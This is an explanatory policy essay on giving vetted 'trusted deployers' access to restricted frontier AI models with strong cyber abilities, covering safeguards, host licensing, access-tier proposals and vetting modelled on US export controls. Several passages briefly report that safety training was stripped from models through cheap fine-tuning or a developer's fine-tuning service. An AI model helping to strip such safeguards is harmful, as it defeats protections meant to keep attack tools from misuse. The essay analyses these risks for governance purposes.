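# Distributing frontier AI through trusted deployers: validation, competition and barriers to entry

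## What a trusted deployer is, and what problem the model addresses

A trusted deployer is an organisation that may offer a restricted AI model to others after being checked and approved by the model's developer or a government. This arrangement lies between publishing a model for anyone to run and keeping it inside one company or government. It became a practical matter in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and GPT, began to limit their strongest computer-security models to approved organisations. The US government also began to take part in approving organisations that year.

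Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break any model access arrangement into three choices: which parts of a model to share, what people may do with them, and which groups may do it. They say loose access can spread dangerous tools, while tight access can hold back useful work and leave a small group to make the decisions. When they wrote, there was little evidence on how large either harm would be.

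### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reported on open models in 2024, describes weights as the values a model has learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and controls its weights, can therefore give others access in two ways. It can publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". Or it can keep the weights on guarded servers and offer an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back without giving customers the weights.

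RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, distinguishes between a model and a system. A system is the model plus everything someone builds around it for a particular use, including the screen the user sees, the data that flows in and the safety filters. The same model can be used in many systems with very different risks. Who the deployers are matters because they build those systems.

Developers have two main kinds of safeguard. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for working attack code, and they can run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so every copy of the weights includes them, but anyone who holds a copy can retrain the model to remove them. Classifiers run on the server, so a downloaded model doesn't include them. Restricted access often means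 the same model with fewer of these blocks. Anthropic, for example, offers approved security professionals its most capable models with "reduced blocking classifiers", according to an October 2026 note on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page for its first restricted-access programme.

Security professionals need such an exception because safeguards based only on the wording of a request work poorly in their field. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both begin by asking where it is, so the obvious solution is to check who is asking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after guardrails on American models blocked its requests.

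The need became pressing when models got good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, had found thousands of serious and previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. These findings are Anthropic's own reports, as is its statement that maintainers have since patched the examples it described.

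Biology is the other field that most worries developers and governments. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay, the academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez write that models' ability to speed up work on biological weapons appears to grow with each generation. They are more tentative about this than about cyber, where they describe the improvement as demonstrated.

### From developer to end user

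Suppose a hospital uses a security product that contains an AI model. The hospital's request goes to the company that makes the product (the deployer), which passes it to a cloud company (the host). The host runs the model using weights that the developer supplied. Some chains are shorter, since developers also sell access to their models directly. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

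A developer that hosts its own model has the most control. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. However, it mostly sees the deployer's traffic, and may not know that a given request comes from a hospital or whether the person typing works there.

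When customers reach a model through a cloud host, the developer may see nothing of how they use it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS copies each model into accounts that only its own staff operate, so by default the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. The host may look for misuse itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's rules and the developers' rules, and makes each customer responsible for what its end users put in.

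Anthropic changed this default for its strongest models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would retain them for 30 days with human review. AWS documentation confirms that Bedrock blocked requests from anyone who had not turned this sharing on. Another version of the documentation labels the setting "legacy" and describes an alternative in which Amazon staff review the content and the developer sees none of it. Anthropic applies its retention rule to customers on all three clouds but exempts some organisations by notice.

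In a trusted-deployer scheme, a developer that reads everything can notice a pattern of abuse spread thinly across several deployers, but it also sees into the business of companies that may be its competitors.

The deployer is closest to the end user. It can filter prompts, watch activity and close accounts, and it is often the only party in the chain that knows whether a customer owns the network it wants to test. The end user sees and controls only its own use. A government is outside the chain but can act on any part of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a US directive, and that OpenAI opened its new model only to customers the administration had approved.

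### The case against publishing everything

Open weights have serious advantages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny, cheaper research, private use on an organisation's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, and lower barriers to entry. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has an interest in open weights because it publishes its own.

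Yet they also state the main objection, which is that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. NTIA explains that a sharing site can take the files down, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI once released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The developer loses all its controls over each downloaded copy. The model's built-in refusals are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large model from Meta for less than $200 of computing.

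How much this matters depends on who can use the result. The largest open models need substantial hardware and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the main danger at the frontier to come from well-resourced attackers rather than lone amateurs. In a 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor them.

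The models have since improved a good deal. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. This makes careless publication look riskier, but it also limits how long restrictions on closed models can work, because an open model with similar skills may be months away.

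Z.ai held back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of further safety work in August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. According to Axios, Z.ai also conceded that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. Trusted access can therefore only delay unrestricted use of an open-weight model.

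### The case against a single controller

The opposite policy is to give nobody outside the developer, or outside one government, access to the full model. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was an early argument against it. Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always be used for harm, so the only way to rule out misuse is to give the public a narrow, supervised service and keep the model itself inside a few companies. The people inside then have a far stronger tool than everybody else, and they can use it to build the next one faster. Outsiders with money or few scruples will try to buy access, steal the model or infiltrate the companies. Howard expected this to concentrate power dangerously, and thought a licensing board would make matters worse because established firms could capture it.

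Asawa and Gonzalez raise a more ordinary version of the worry. If a few companies supply everyone, each becomes a single point of failure for the businesses built on it. Those companies also know the risks best and have a commercial interest in rules that limit competition. Letting a government choose instead does not solve the problem. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* was written after the US directive of June and Executive Order 14409, which set up early government access to the most capable models. It warns that who may use these models is increasingly being decided outside open politics.

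Howard proposed regulating harmful uses and letting the models circulate, arguing that most people are not malicious and that defenders with good tools will outnumber attackers. This argument depends on whether outnumbering attackers helps. The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the standard reply from computer security, that defenders have to cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one. If that is right, equal access favours attackers, at least until defenders have had time to fix their weaknesses, and there is a case for giving defenders access first.

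Trusted deployers partly address each objection. The developer can still monitor use and revoke access, and customers have more than one seller. But the developer also keeps the weights and decides whom to admit, so Howard's complaint about unequal power largely still applies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more ambitious variant, in which a licensed body in another country would receive the model itself and offer API access to local users. That would spread control further, but it would also create another copy of the weights to guard.

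### Serving others and serving oneself

Many of the organisations in today's access programmes are vetted users, meaning organisations or people admitted to use a restricted model for their own work. They do not deploy it to others. The American label "trusted partner" covers both vetted users and trusted deployers, which makes it easy to overestimate how widely a model is on sale.

JPMorganChase is a vetted user. It was the only bank among the named launch partners of Project Glasswing, which was meant to let members find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* quotes the bank's chief executive as saying that it was testing Mythos. If its rivals had no access, JPMorganChase might suffer fewer break-ins than they did, which would give it an advantage in banking. But nobody buys vulnerability scans from JPMorganChase, so admitting it, or fifty other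 banks, does not help a small manufacturer that wants one.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the page for its partner programme, shows that CrowdStrike, a security software company, uses OpenAI's cyber models inside Falcon, a product it sells, to assess customers' cloud risks. OpenAI lets partners either build the model into a product or have their own trained staff operate it for a client. Partners cannot pass on raw access, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the customer gets only the findings. A security company outside the programme has to compete for the same customers without the model. Those customers may have no direct access either, so the number of sellers OpenAI admits affects what they pay and how much choice they have.

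CrowdStrike was also a launch partner of Project Glasswing. It is a vetted user when it searches its own code with Mythos, and a trusted deployer when it sells a service that runs on OpenAI's models. Because the role depends on the activity, a scheme's terms have to cover activities as well as firms. Software vendors can be mistaken for trusted deployers because their work with the model benefits so many people. Anthropic later admitted to the project many companies and nonprofits whose code other organisations depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A vendor that repairs its own code with the model helps those people, but it doesn't sell them the model's abilities or add to competition among deployers.

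The European Union's AI Act defines a deployer more broadly, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. JPMorganChase would qualify by using AI to scan its own code, while a company that sells an AI product under its own name will often be a "provider" instead.

### What every scheme has to decide

Whoever runs a scheme must settle who qualifies, how many to admit, and who gains from the checks.

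The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes "trusted partner" status as one of the most sought-after designations in corporate America and reports that companies are unsure how to get it. OpenAI invites security firms to apply to its own programme but warns that expressing interest guarantees neither admission nor access to a model.

Each additional deployer adds risk, because it might be careless with its customers or have its credentials stolen. But it also gives buyers another seller, perhaps the only one that serves a particular country or a trade with little money to spend.

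The gains from checking deployers are the hardest to judge from outside. Discussing Anthropic's proposals for open models, Mishcon de Reya observes that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a small open-source team. The same applies to deployers, because a fixed-price audit is a far greater burden for a firm of twenty people than for one of twenty thousand. Large firms may also already have the security staff and certificates that an examiner looks for. Even a check made in good faith can therefore turn away a newcomer that would have been just as safe.

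## Choosing what to restrict and how to share it

Before anyone applies to a trusted-deployer scheme, its designer has to choose which of the model's abilities to restrict and in what form approved deployers will get them. A deployer might get a login, a copy running in somebody else's data centre, or the weights. The form determines how much the developer can see and undo later, and therefore how thorough the checks on applicants must be.

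### Which capability to restrict

A scheme can restrict a whole model or only some of what it does. Restricting the whole model is easier to enforce, but it withholds harmless uses, such as drafting letters, from everyone outside the scheme. The developer can instead keep the model on general sale and block only a few abilities for unapproved customers, such as writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system). Blocking abilities works only if the developer can reliably tell the requests it should block from the rest.

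Toh and Jain rank three kinds of evidence about how dangerous a model is. A developer knows how much computing a model's training will use before it starts, but this is a rough guide to danger that gets worse as training methods improve. Benchmark scores are more informative, although test questions can leak into the training data. The best and most expensive evidence comes from testing directly whether the model helps someone carry out a biological, chemical or computer attack. Toh and Jain want these tests to count most in deciding which models belong in the most restricted tier.

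A model that does alarmingly well on such a test may still not be worth restricting. If a free, downloadable model has the same ability, an attacker will use that one, and the restriction will fall mainly on people who follow the rules. The designer should therefore compare the model with the best open-weight alternative. The comparison also has to cover what customers can build around each model, because a model that can't complete a break-in alone may succeed once someone gives it hacking tools and lets it try a thousand times.

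Security capabilities are hard to restrict by subject because defenders and attackers make the same requests. It may be better to restrict them by how independently the model acts. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy that starts at level 0, where a system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single exchange, with human confirmation. At level 3 it acts for long periods with delegated authority, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A designer could let many deployers offer exploit-writing at level 1 and reserve unsupervised attack simulations for a few.

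Restricting an ability can also leave defenders behind, because attackers may still get it from open models, theft or their own research. Some security researchers call this an "offensive overhang". The harm is greatest where defenders could act quickly on what they learn. A company can often fix a flaw in its software within weeks of finding it, but nobody can develop a vaccine that fast after learning how a new pathogen might work. Early access for defenders therefore makes more sense in cybersecurity than in biology, where it may be reasonable to admit fewer people and keep the restriction for longer.

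### What the developer can still see and undo

A developer that offers its model through an API with all safeguards in place keeps every control that comes with hosting the model itself. The main weak point is fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A developer can detect such an attempt and cut off the customer, but it may prefer not to offer fine-tuning of a restricted model at all.

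A developer that removes some safeguards from an API can still monitor use and close accounts, but it now has to notice misuse that the safeguards would have blocked. Closing an account stops further requests but does not take back an exploit the model has already written. The developer can limit the damage by narrowing each permission. A deployer approved for security testing does not need relaxed biology filters, and the permission can apply to a few named employees instead of the whole company.

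When several clouds host a model, deployers can choose their supplier and keep running if one host fails. The developer may lose its view of customers, as on Amazon's Bedrock, unless it makes data sharing a condition of use, as Anthropic did for its strongest models. Revoking access also becomes harder because the developer needs each host to act. A deployer expelled from one cloud can move its work to another that hasn't been told of the removal. A scheme with several hosts therefore needs a shared list of approved deployers and a requirement that every host act on removals within a fixed time.

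When licensed hosts hold the weights, the developer can monitor only what the hosts agree to report or let it inspect. It can end a licence and sue, but it can't be sure that the host has deleted every copy. The host can also change the model. Toh and Jain point out that a safety test applies to the version tested, and that anyone with the weights can produce versions that would have failed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels research centre, describes evidence that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards through small changes without noticing. A licence should therefore require a new test after each change. The advantage of licensing over open publication is that the weights go to a short list of known holders, all with a business to lose.

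In the most restrictive form, a government or developer gives no one else access to the model. It uses the model itself to attack other organisations' networks, with their consent, and gives them a list of what it found. Because it makes every request, it can see them all, but it is also the only seller and can serve only as many organisations as its staff can handle. OpenAI's partner programme uses a version of this in which several security firms, rather than the developer, sell the service.

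### Z.ai's licence for large hosts

Z.ai tried a mild form of host licensing in August 2026, when it published the weights of GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release by the IT company noze, the licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. The MIT licence is a short standard text that lets people use, change and sell software freely.

The condition covers companies that sell a "model as a service", which the licence defines as letting third parties run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review. Companies are exempt if they build the model into particular features of a product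 for end users, or if they only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

This reverses the usual problem with validation, because the largest firms carry the burden and newcomers carry none. It is a rather odd safety measure, since the threshold counts all of a group's revenue. A giant retailer with a small cloud business would need a review, while a specialist host with far more users of GLM-5.3 might not. The biggest clouds are also the hosts most likely to have good security already. But the clause does give Z.ai leverage over companies that could undersell its API, and because Z.ai sets the terms of the review, an applicant can't know in advance how to pass.

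Nothing technical stops a host from ignoring the clause either. *GLM 5.3* (2026), the model's record on Hugging Face, lists 442,064 downloads and shows that downloading it requires no approval from the site. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licence terms restrain much in practice, citing allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in Meta's licence. A multinational cloud company is easier to sue than an army, so Z.ai's clause may restrain the companies it targets more effectively than it restrains dangerous users.

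The clause also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released under the plain MIT licence. By noze's count, Flash had been downloaded almost five times as often as the larger model by 2 September. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports that Flash matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability at about a fortieth of the price.

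Custom terms of this kind had been growing less common. Brand and Lambert (2026) recount in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Meta and the Chinese developer of Qwen once attached their own licences to open models. Then DeepSeek, another Chinese company, switched to the MIT licence with its R1 model, and many Chinese developers adopted standard licences in 2025.

### Proposals for deciding who gets access

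Shevlane named the general approach in *Structured access* (2022). As Toh and Jain summarise it, the developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw access. Today's restricted APIs are examples. The developer still decides who gets access, and later proposals either help it decide better or give that decision to somebody else.

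"Differential access", a proposal from 2025, belongs to the first group. It aims to give cyber defenders a lead over attackers, which takes more than keeping tools from attackers. The developer measures what its model can do and sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It then looks for the defenders best placed to achieve that goal, rating candidates on how safely and competently they could use the model and how many others depend on them.

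The developer's next step depends on the risk. It can promote low-risk tools to as many defenders as possible, with subsidies if necessary. For riskier tools, it can manage access by checking identities and controlling who gets which functions. For the most dangerous tools, it can deny access by default and admit only a few selected users under continuous monitoring. The boundaries between these policies are not sharp, and a developer can combine them.

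Such a scheme needs deployers to help protect organisations like hospitals. Many people depend on a hospital, but it may not have the staff to use a powerful hacking model safely. Giving it direct access would be risky, and refusing would leave it exposed to attacks. A security firm with access can use the model on the hospital's behalf. Differential access therefore favours software suppliers and security providers when places are limited, because their work protects others.

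"Regulated source", proposed in 2023, would take the decision about what to share away from developers. A regulator would set public standards, and organisations that met them would have to share code and know-how with one another. This was meant to weaken the race between companies, since a company would gain little from a lead it had to share. Its author considered the International Atomic Energy Agency the closest existing example, but noted that the agency can't make a company share its technology.

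A critic objected that this is more centralised than closed source, because everyone would need the regulator's permission, whereas under closed source anyone can write a program and decide who may use it. The author replied that more organisations would end up with the technology, because all those that qualified would share it. He conceded that this would fail if the standards suited only a few companies, and wanted the regulator to help new entrants qualify. His reply therefore depends on how many organisations qualify. If only two did, the regulator would have added a barrier without spreading the technology more widely.

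Another critic expected someone to leak the shared files, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model. The author answered that organisations generally keep important private keys secret. But a key normally stays with one owner, while regulated source gives the same files to many members, and each new member makes a leak more likely.

Toh and Jain also want public bodies to decide, but their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (2026) would share access to models rather than the developer's code. The first tier, for learning, offers deliberately limited models that anyone can download anonymously. The second, for research and business, requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models get stronger. In the third, vetted organisations use frontier models through hosted services that log their activity, and nobody can download the weights.

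An independent body would place each system in a tier by scoring it from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest score determines the tier:

*T* = max(*T<sub>C</sub>*, *T<sub>A</sub>*, *T<sub>D</sub>*, *T<sub>S</sub>*)

Suppose a company sells a programming tutor that scores 1 for use, 1 for consequences and 2 for autonomy, but 3 for capability because it can write advanced exploits. The 3 puts it in the third tier, even if its purpose is harmless. This stops developers from escaping the rules by relabelling a product, but it also restricts the whole tutor because of one skill. To avoid that, the body would have to score a version with exploit-writing blocked as a separate system. That would be defensible for a hosted model, where customers can't remove the block, but not for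 one whose weights are public.

Toh and Jain add a limit on how widely anyone may share a system. If *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download, then *X* must not exceed a ceiling *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*). The ceiling falls as capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*) or possible consequences (*D*) rise, and it rises with demonstrated safety (*S*). They give no numerical values for *B*, so a regulator can use the formula to judge whether access should widen or narrow as these factors change, but not how many deployers to admit.

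Özcan and colleagues address a later decision, when to publish the weights. They want developers to publish them only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks, with independent institutes setting the thresholds and governments enforcing them. They note that one company can currently publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The evidence would have to be strong, because it must cover whatever people do to the model after downloading it.

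Models can also be classified by audience as universal, restricted or controlled. Everyone can use a universal model, people who appear to act in good faith can use a restricted one, and only a few developers or government agencies can use a controlled one. A staged release can move from controlled to restricted to universal. The argument for stopping at "restricted" is that a model built for everybody must withstand malicious users, and the training that achieves this may make it less useful and less reliable for honest ones. Science could therefore advance faster with a model designed only for people acting in good faith, but this approach depends entirely on identifying them.

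This was the main dispute over the "Glasswing Standard", from a 2026 forum post called *Proposal*. The post proposes making Anthropic's Project Glasswing a routine for the whole industry. Developers and the government would agree on one group of organisations that gets each new model two or three months early. Members would use each model to improve their own security and report regularly on whether they think it is safe to release. The reports would be advisory at first, but over time they would show which organisations judge models well. Later, a release might require the approval of a supermajority of members.

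A commenter objected that any realistic test of trustworthiness will favour organisations that are already powerful and those they vouch for. Attackers have a strong incentive to work at passing the checks, while busy defenders may not bother. Approval also goes to organisations, although individuals type the requests. The post's author answered that early access is short, that developers can see what members do with the model, and that membership could rotate. The commenter expected the replacements to come from the same small circle and thought a few months was a large part of a model's useful life. The public might also never get the full version, as when Anthropic kept Mythos restricted and released the weaker Fable.

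The author's reply works better for vetted users than for deployers. A bank that repairs its systems two months before its rivals gets a modest and temporary advantage, but a security company that can sell a new service two months early may sign customers to multi-year contracts. Rotation would not undo that advantage, so a scheme that admits deployers early should admit competing ones on the same day.

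Asawa and Gonzalez think there are alternatives to releasing weights without restriction or concentrating frontier AI in a few powerful laboratories. They propose non-profit institutions with enough computing power and talent to work at the frontier, funded permanently by governments, industry and philanthropists. Developers could let trusted researchers examine a model's internals through secure arrangements. Public standards, not developers, would determine who gets access, what they study and when they lose it. They compare this to patents, which protect an inventor for a time in exchange for an explanation of the invention. They leave the details open. Their plan would do more to spread knowledge about the models than to widen their use, so a small security firm would still need a deployer programme. But the new institutions could train examiners who work for neither the developer nor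 the applicant.

| Proposal | What is shared | With whom | Who decides | When access widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access (2022) | Abilities, through a controlled interface | Customers who accept the developer's rules | The developer | When the developer chooses |
| Regulated source (2023) | Code and know-how | Every organisation that meets the standards | A public regulator | When another organisation qualifies |
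| Differential access (2025) | Cyber abilities, from open tools to closely supervised use | Defenders, chosen by skill and importance | Mainly the developer | When the relative risk falls, or better controls make more defenders safe to admit |
| Tiered open-weight release (2025) | Weights | The public, if the model passes | Developers, under outside standards | When evidence shows that the risks are manageable |
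| Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (2026) | Open weights at the bottom, hosted access at the top | The public, registered users or vetted organisations | Independent evaluation bodies | When the developer supplies missing evidence of safety |
| Universal, restricted, controlled | The model | Everyone, good-faith users or a few institutions | Not specified | In stages, with no fixed test |
| Glasswing Standard (2026) | Early use of a new model | An agreed group of organisations | The developer at first, perhaps the group or government later | After two or three months, if the reports are good |
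| Public-interest institutions (2026) | Knowledge, computing and access to model internals | Independent researchers | Public governance standards | Not specified |

### How long a restriction can matter

Most of these proposals contain little about competing open-weight models, which limit how long any restriction can work. If a developer restricts an ability for *D* months and an open model matches it after *L* months, the restriction keeps the ability from attackers for at most the shorter of the two periods. If *L* is less than *D*, attackers have an alternative for the remaining months, while an excluded security firm still can't offer its customers the model that its approved competitors use.

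The value of *L* depends on the task. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of roughly 5 to 22 months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, but that estimate is now too old to plan around. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a lag of about four months in cybersecurity, but it covers only one pair of models. Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model, was not one that developers had restricted, so the lag behind restricted models could well be longer.

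Results for GLM-5.3 support the same conclusion. noze reports that Z.ai claimed the best result so far on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 security tasks. On ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within the smaller of two time budgets. That was several times what Z.ai measured for Kimi K3, a Chinese rival, but fewer than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 solved. Two scores were listed for each of those models, and the lower ones were 216 and 181. The comparison is rough because Z.ai does not appear to have run the American models itself. Even so, an open model seems to have caught up on some security work while remaining well behind on exploits. A designer could lift restrictions on that security work while keeping them on exploit development.

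People disagree about how much danger this catching up creates. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a stake in that view because it sells a closed alternative. The article suggests the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, citing a joint July test of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI institutes. Expensive hardware requirements may not slow attackers for long, since by 2 September outside developers had made compressed versions of GLM-5.3 that run on cheaper machines.

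If the lag for cyber is roughly four months, the two or three months of early access in the Glasswing Standard would fit within it. A restriction with no end date would outlast its security purpose, which is a reason to include an expiry clause or at least to review the restriction whenever a strong open model appears.

Slow vetting also uses up this time. If vetting takes *v* months, a deployer has min(*D*, *L*) − *v* months to protect its customers before attackers catch up. With a lag of four months, a firm approved in two weeks has three and a half months. A firm approved after three months has only one, and may already have lost its customers to a competitor that the developer admitted on the first day.

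## Checking that a deployer can be trusted

Validation starts with an application, and US export controls already include a detailed one. Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a foreign company once, and suppliers can then send it listed goods without a new licence for each order. The BIS rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. A data centre that buys advanced AI chips and rents them out resembles a trusted deployer, because the government can examine the company but its customers will use the chips.

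BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists the evidence that applicants had to submit as of June 2026. Most of this evidence would also be useful for checking a company that wants to offer a restricted model.

### Who the applicant is and what it wants

The examiner first establishes the applicant's identity. BIS asks for every name a company does business under and the street address of every site, not a post office box. It also asks about owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures and ties to governments or armed forces. These documents show that the company exists and who owns it on paper.

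An attacker can get past this check by setting up a company whose director secretly acts for somebody else, or by buying a small firm with a good reputation. Examiners can make that harder by tracing ownership to the people who control the company. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* summarises official guidance on the warning signs chip sellers should watch for, which include a residential address, a sudden jump in orders and a data centre without adequate infrastructure. Many honest start-ups work from home, so a residential address is a reason to look further before deciding.

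The applicant then explains what it wants the access for. BIS asks data centres why they need each controlled item and how much computing each use will take. A model developer could ask which restricted abilities the deployer needs, which product will use them, and why the ordinary model isn't enough. Past contracts and references show whether the plan fits the company's existing business, but they can't show what it will do later. An applicant could lie convincingly about running a legitimate security business, and a legitimate business may employ someone who sells attacks on the side.

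The stated purpose becomes more useful after admission, when the developer can compare it with what the deployer does. If a company asked for access to test online shops and then sends thousands of requests about power stations, it needs to explain why.

### Whether it can control its staff and customers

BIS asks for a description of the physical and computer security at each site, the rules for employee access, and plans for vetting staff, logging activity and handling incidents. It also asks about the network and the outside companies that service it, since an intruder may come in through one of them.

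*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks in giving outsiders access to a model. The paper covers organisations that test models, but several of the risks apply equally to deployers. In "credential compromise", someone obtains an approved person's login. In "access persistence", an outsider can still get in after their permission should have ended. The paper recommends giving each person only the access their work requires, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that a break-in will happen.

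A security plan doesn't show that a company follows it, and the company can buy one from a consultant. A security certificate may cover the company's head office but not the team that will use the model. A test attack on the systems that will hold the model's credentials is much better evidence of security. Background checks find employees with a criminal record, but they miss first offenders and anyone who takes a bribe later.

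The examiner must also check whether the deployer can monitor its customers. BIS asked some data centres for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented them from sharing it, and asked cloud providers how they manage customers' identities and access. A deployer of a cyber model should also show how it confirms that a customer owns the network it wants to test, how it would notice a customer reselling an account, and how fast it can close accounts.

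Written procedures are easy to produce, and a deployer can hand over its tidiest customer files, so the examiner should choose the files itself and repeat the checks on them. It can also have a few invented customers with suspicious stories apply for accounts and see how many are accepted. This may reveal that the sales staff at an honest company overrule its security staff, which ownership documents would not show.

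### Contracts, logs and removal

BIS requires a signed statement in which the company accepts the limits on use, promises to keep records and agrees to inspections by US officials. The signer must have authority to bind the company. A contract for a restricted model should add a deadline for reporting incidents, a ban on passing on raw access, and a duty to impose the same limits on customers. Signing gives the developer grounds to sue, which is useful only if the company has assets that a court can reach. It isn't evidence of honesty, because a fraudulent applicant would sign too.

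The VEU rules treat everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, so a company must promptly report any material change, even while BIS is still considering the application. Without that duty, a company could describe its owners truthfully when it applied and later be sold without telling BIS.

Logs let the developer check whether the deployer keeps its promises. Approved data centres had to report twice a year on the chips they had received, how they were using their computing capacity, and what each customer did with it. The report for January to June was due on 15 July, so BIS might not learn about a customer who arrived on 1 January until six and a half months later. That is far too slow for a model that can write an exploit in an afternoon. Its deployers need to log every request as it happens, with the customer's identity and the authorisation for the work, and give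 the developer or an auditor quick access to the entries.

A dishonest deployer can leave requests out of its logs. The developer can catch this by comparing totals. If its servers handled 14,000 requests and the deployer's logs show only 10,000, then 4,000 are unaccounted for. This comparison won't catch a deployer that logs every request under a false customer name, so auditors should also contact some of the customers.

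Approval should expire unless the deployer renews it. At renewal, the examiner checks the ownership again, reviews incidents and compares use since the last approval with the stated purpose. Between renewals, the VEU rules allow the government to revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. Suspension is useful when the facts are unclear, because the developer can act the same day and reverse the decision later.

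After a deployer is removed, its owners may apply again under another name, and its old credentials may still work at a second cloud host. The developer therefore needs to record the people behind the removed company and cancel all of its logins. The developer should also help the company's honest customers move to another deployer. Otherwise a hospital, for example, may lose its protection because its supplier broke the rules.

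### Customers the developer never sees

A developer can vet a direct user by checking the organisation that will send the requests, but to vet a deployer it has to judge how well the deployer will vet its own customers, most of which will sign up after the check is over. The deployer earns money only from the customers it accepts, so it has an incentive to accept them. Toh and Jain want every use of a frontier model to be traceable to an accountable party, but a developer may be able to trace a request only as far as the deployer.

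The chip trade has had this problem on a large scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres in nearby countries. A chip seller could check such a data centre thoroughly, find a real business, and still supply computing to a company that BIS wanted to exclude.

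BIS issued a rule against this in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for those companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers access through intermediaries and that suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

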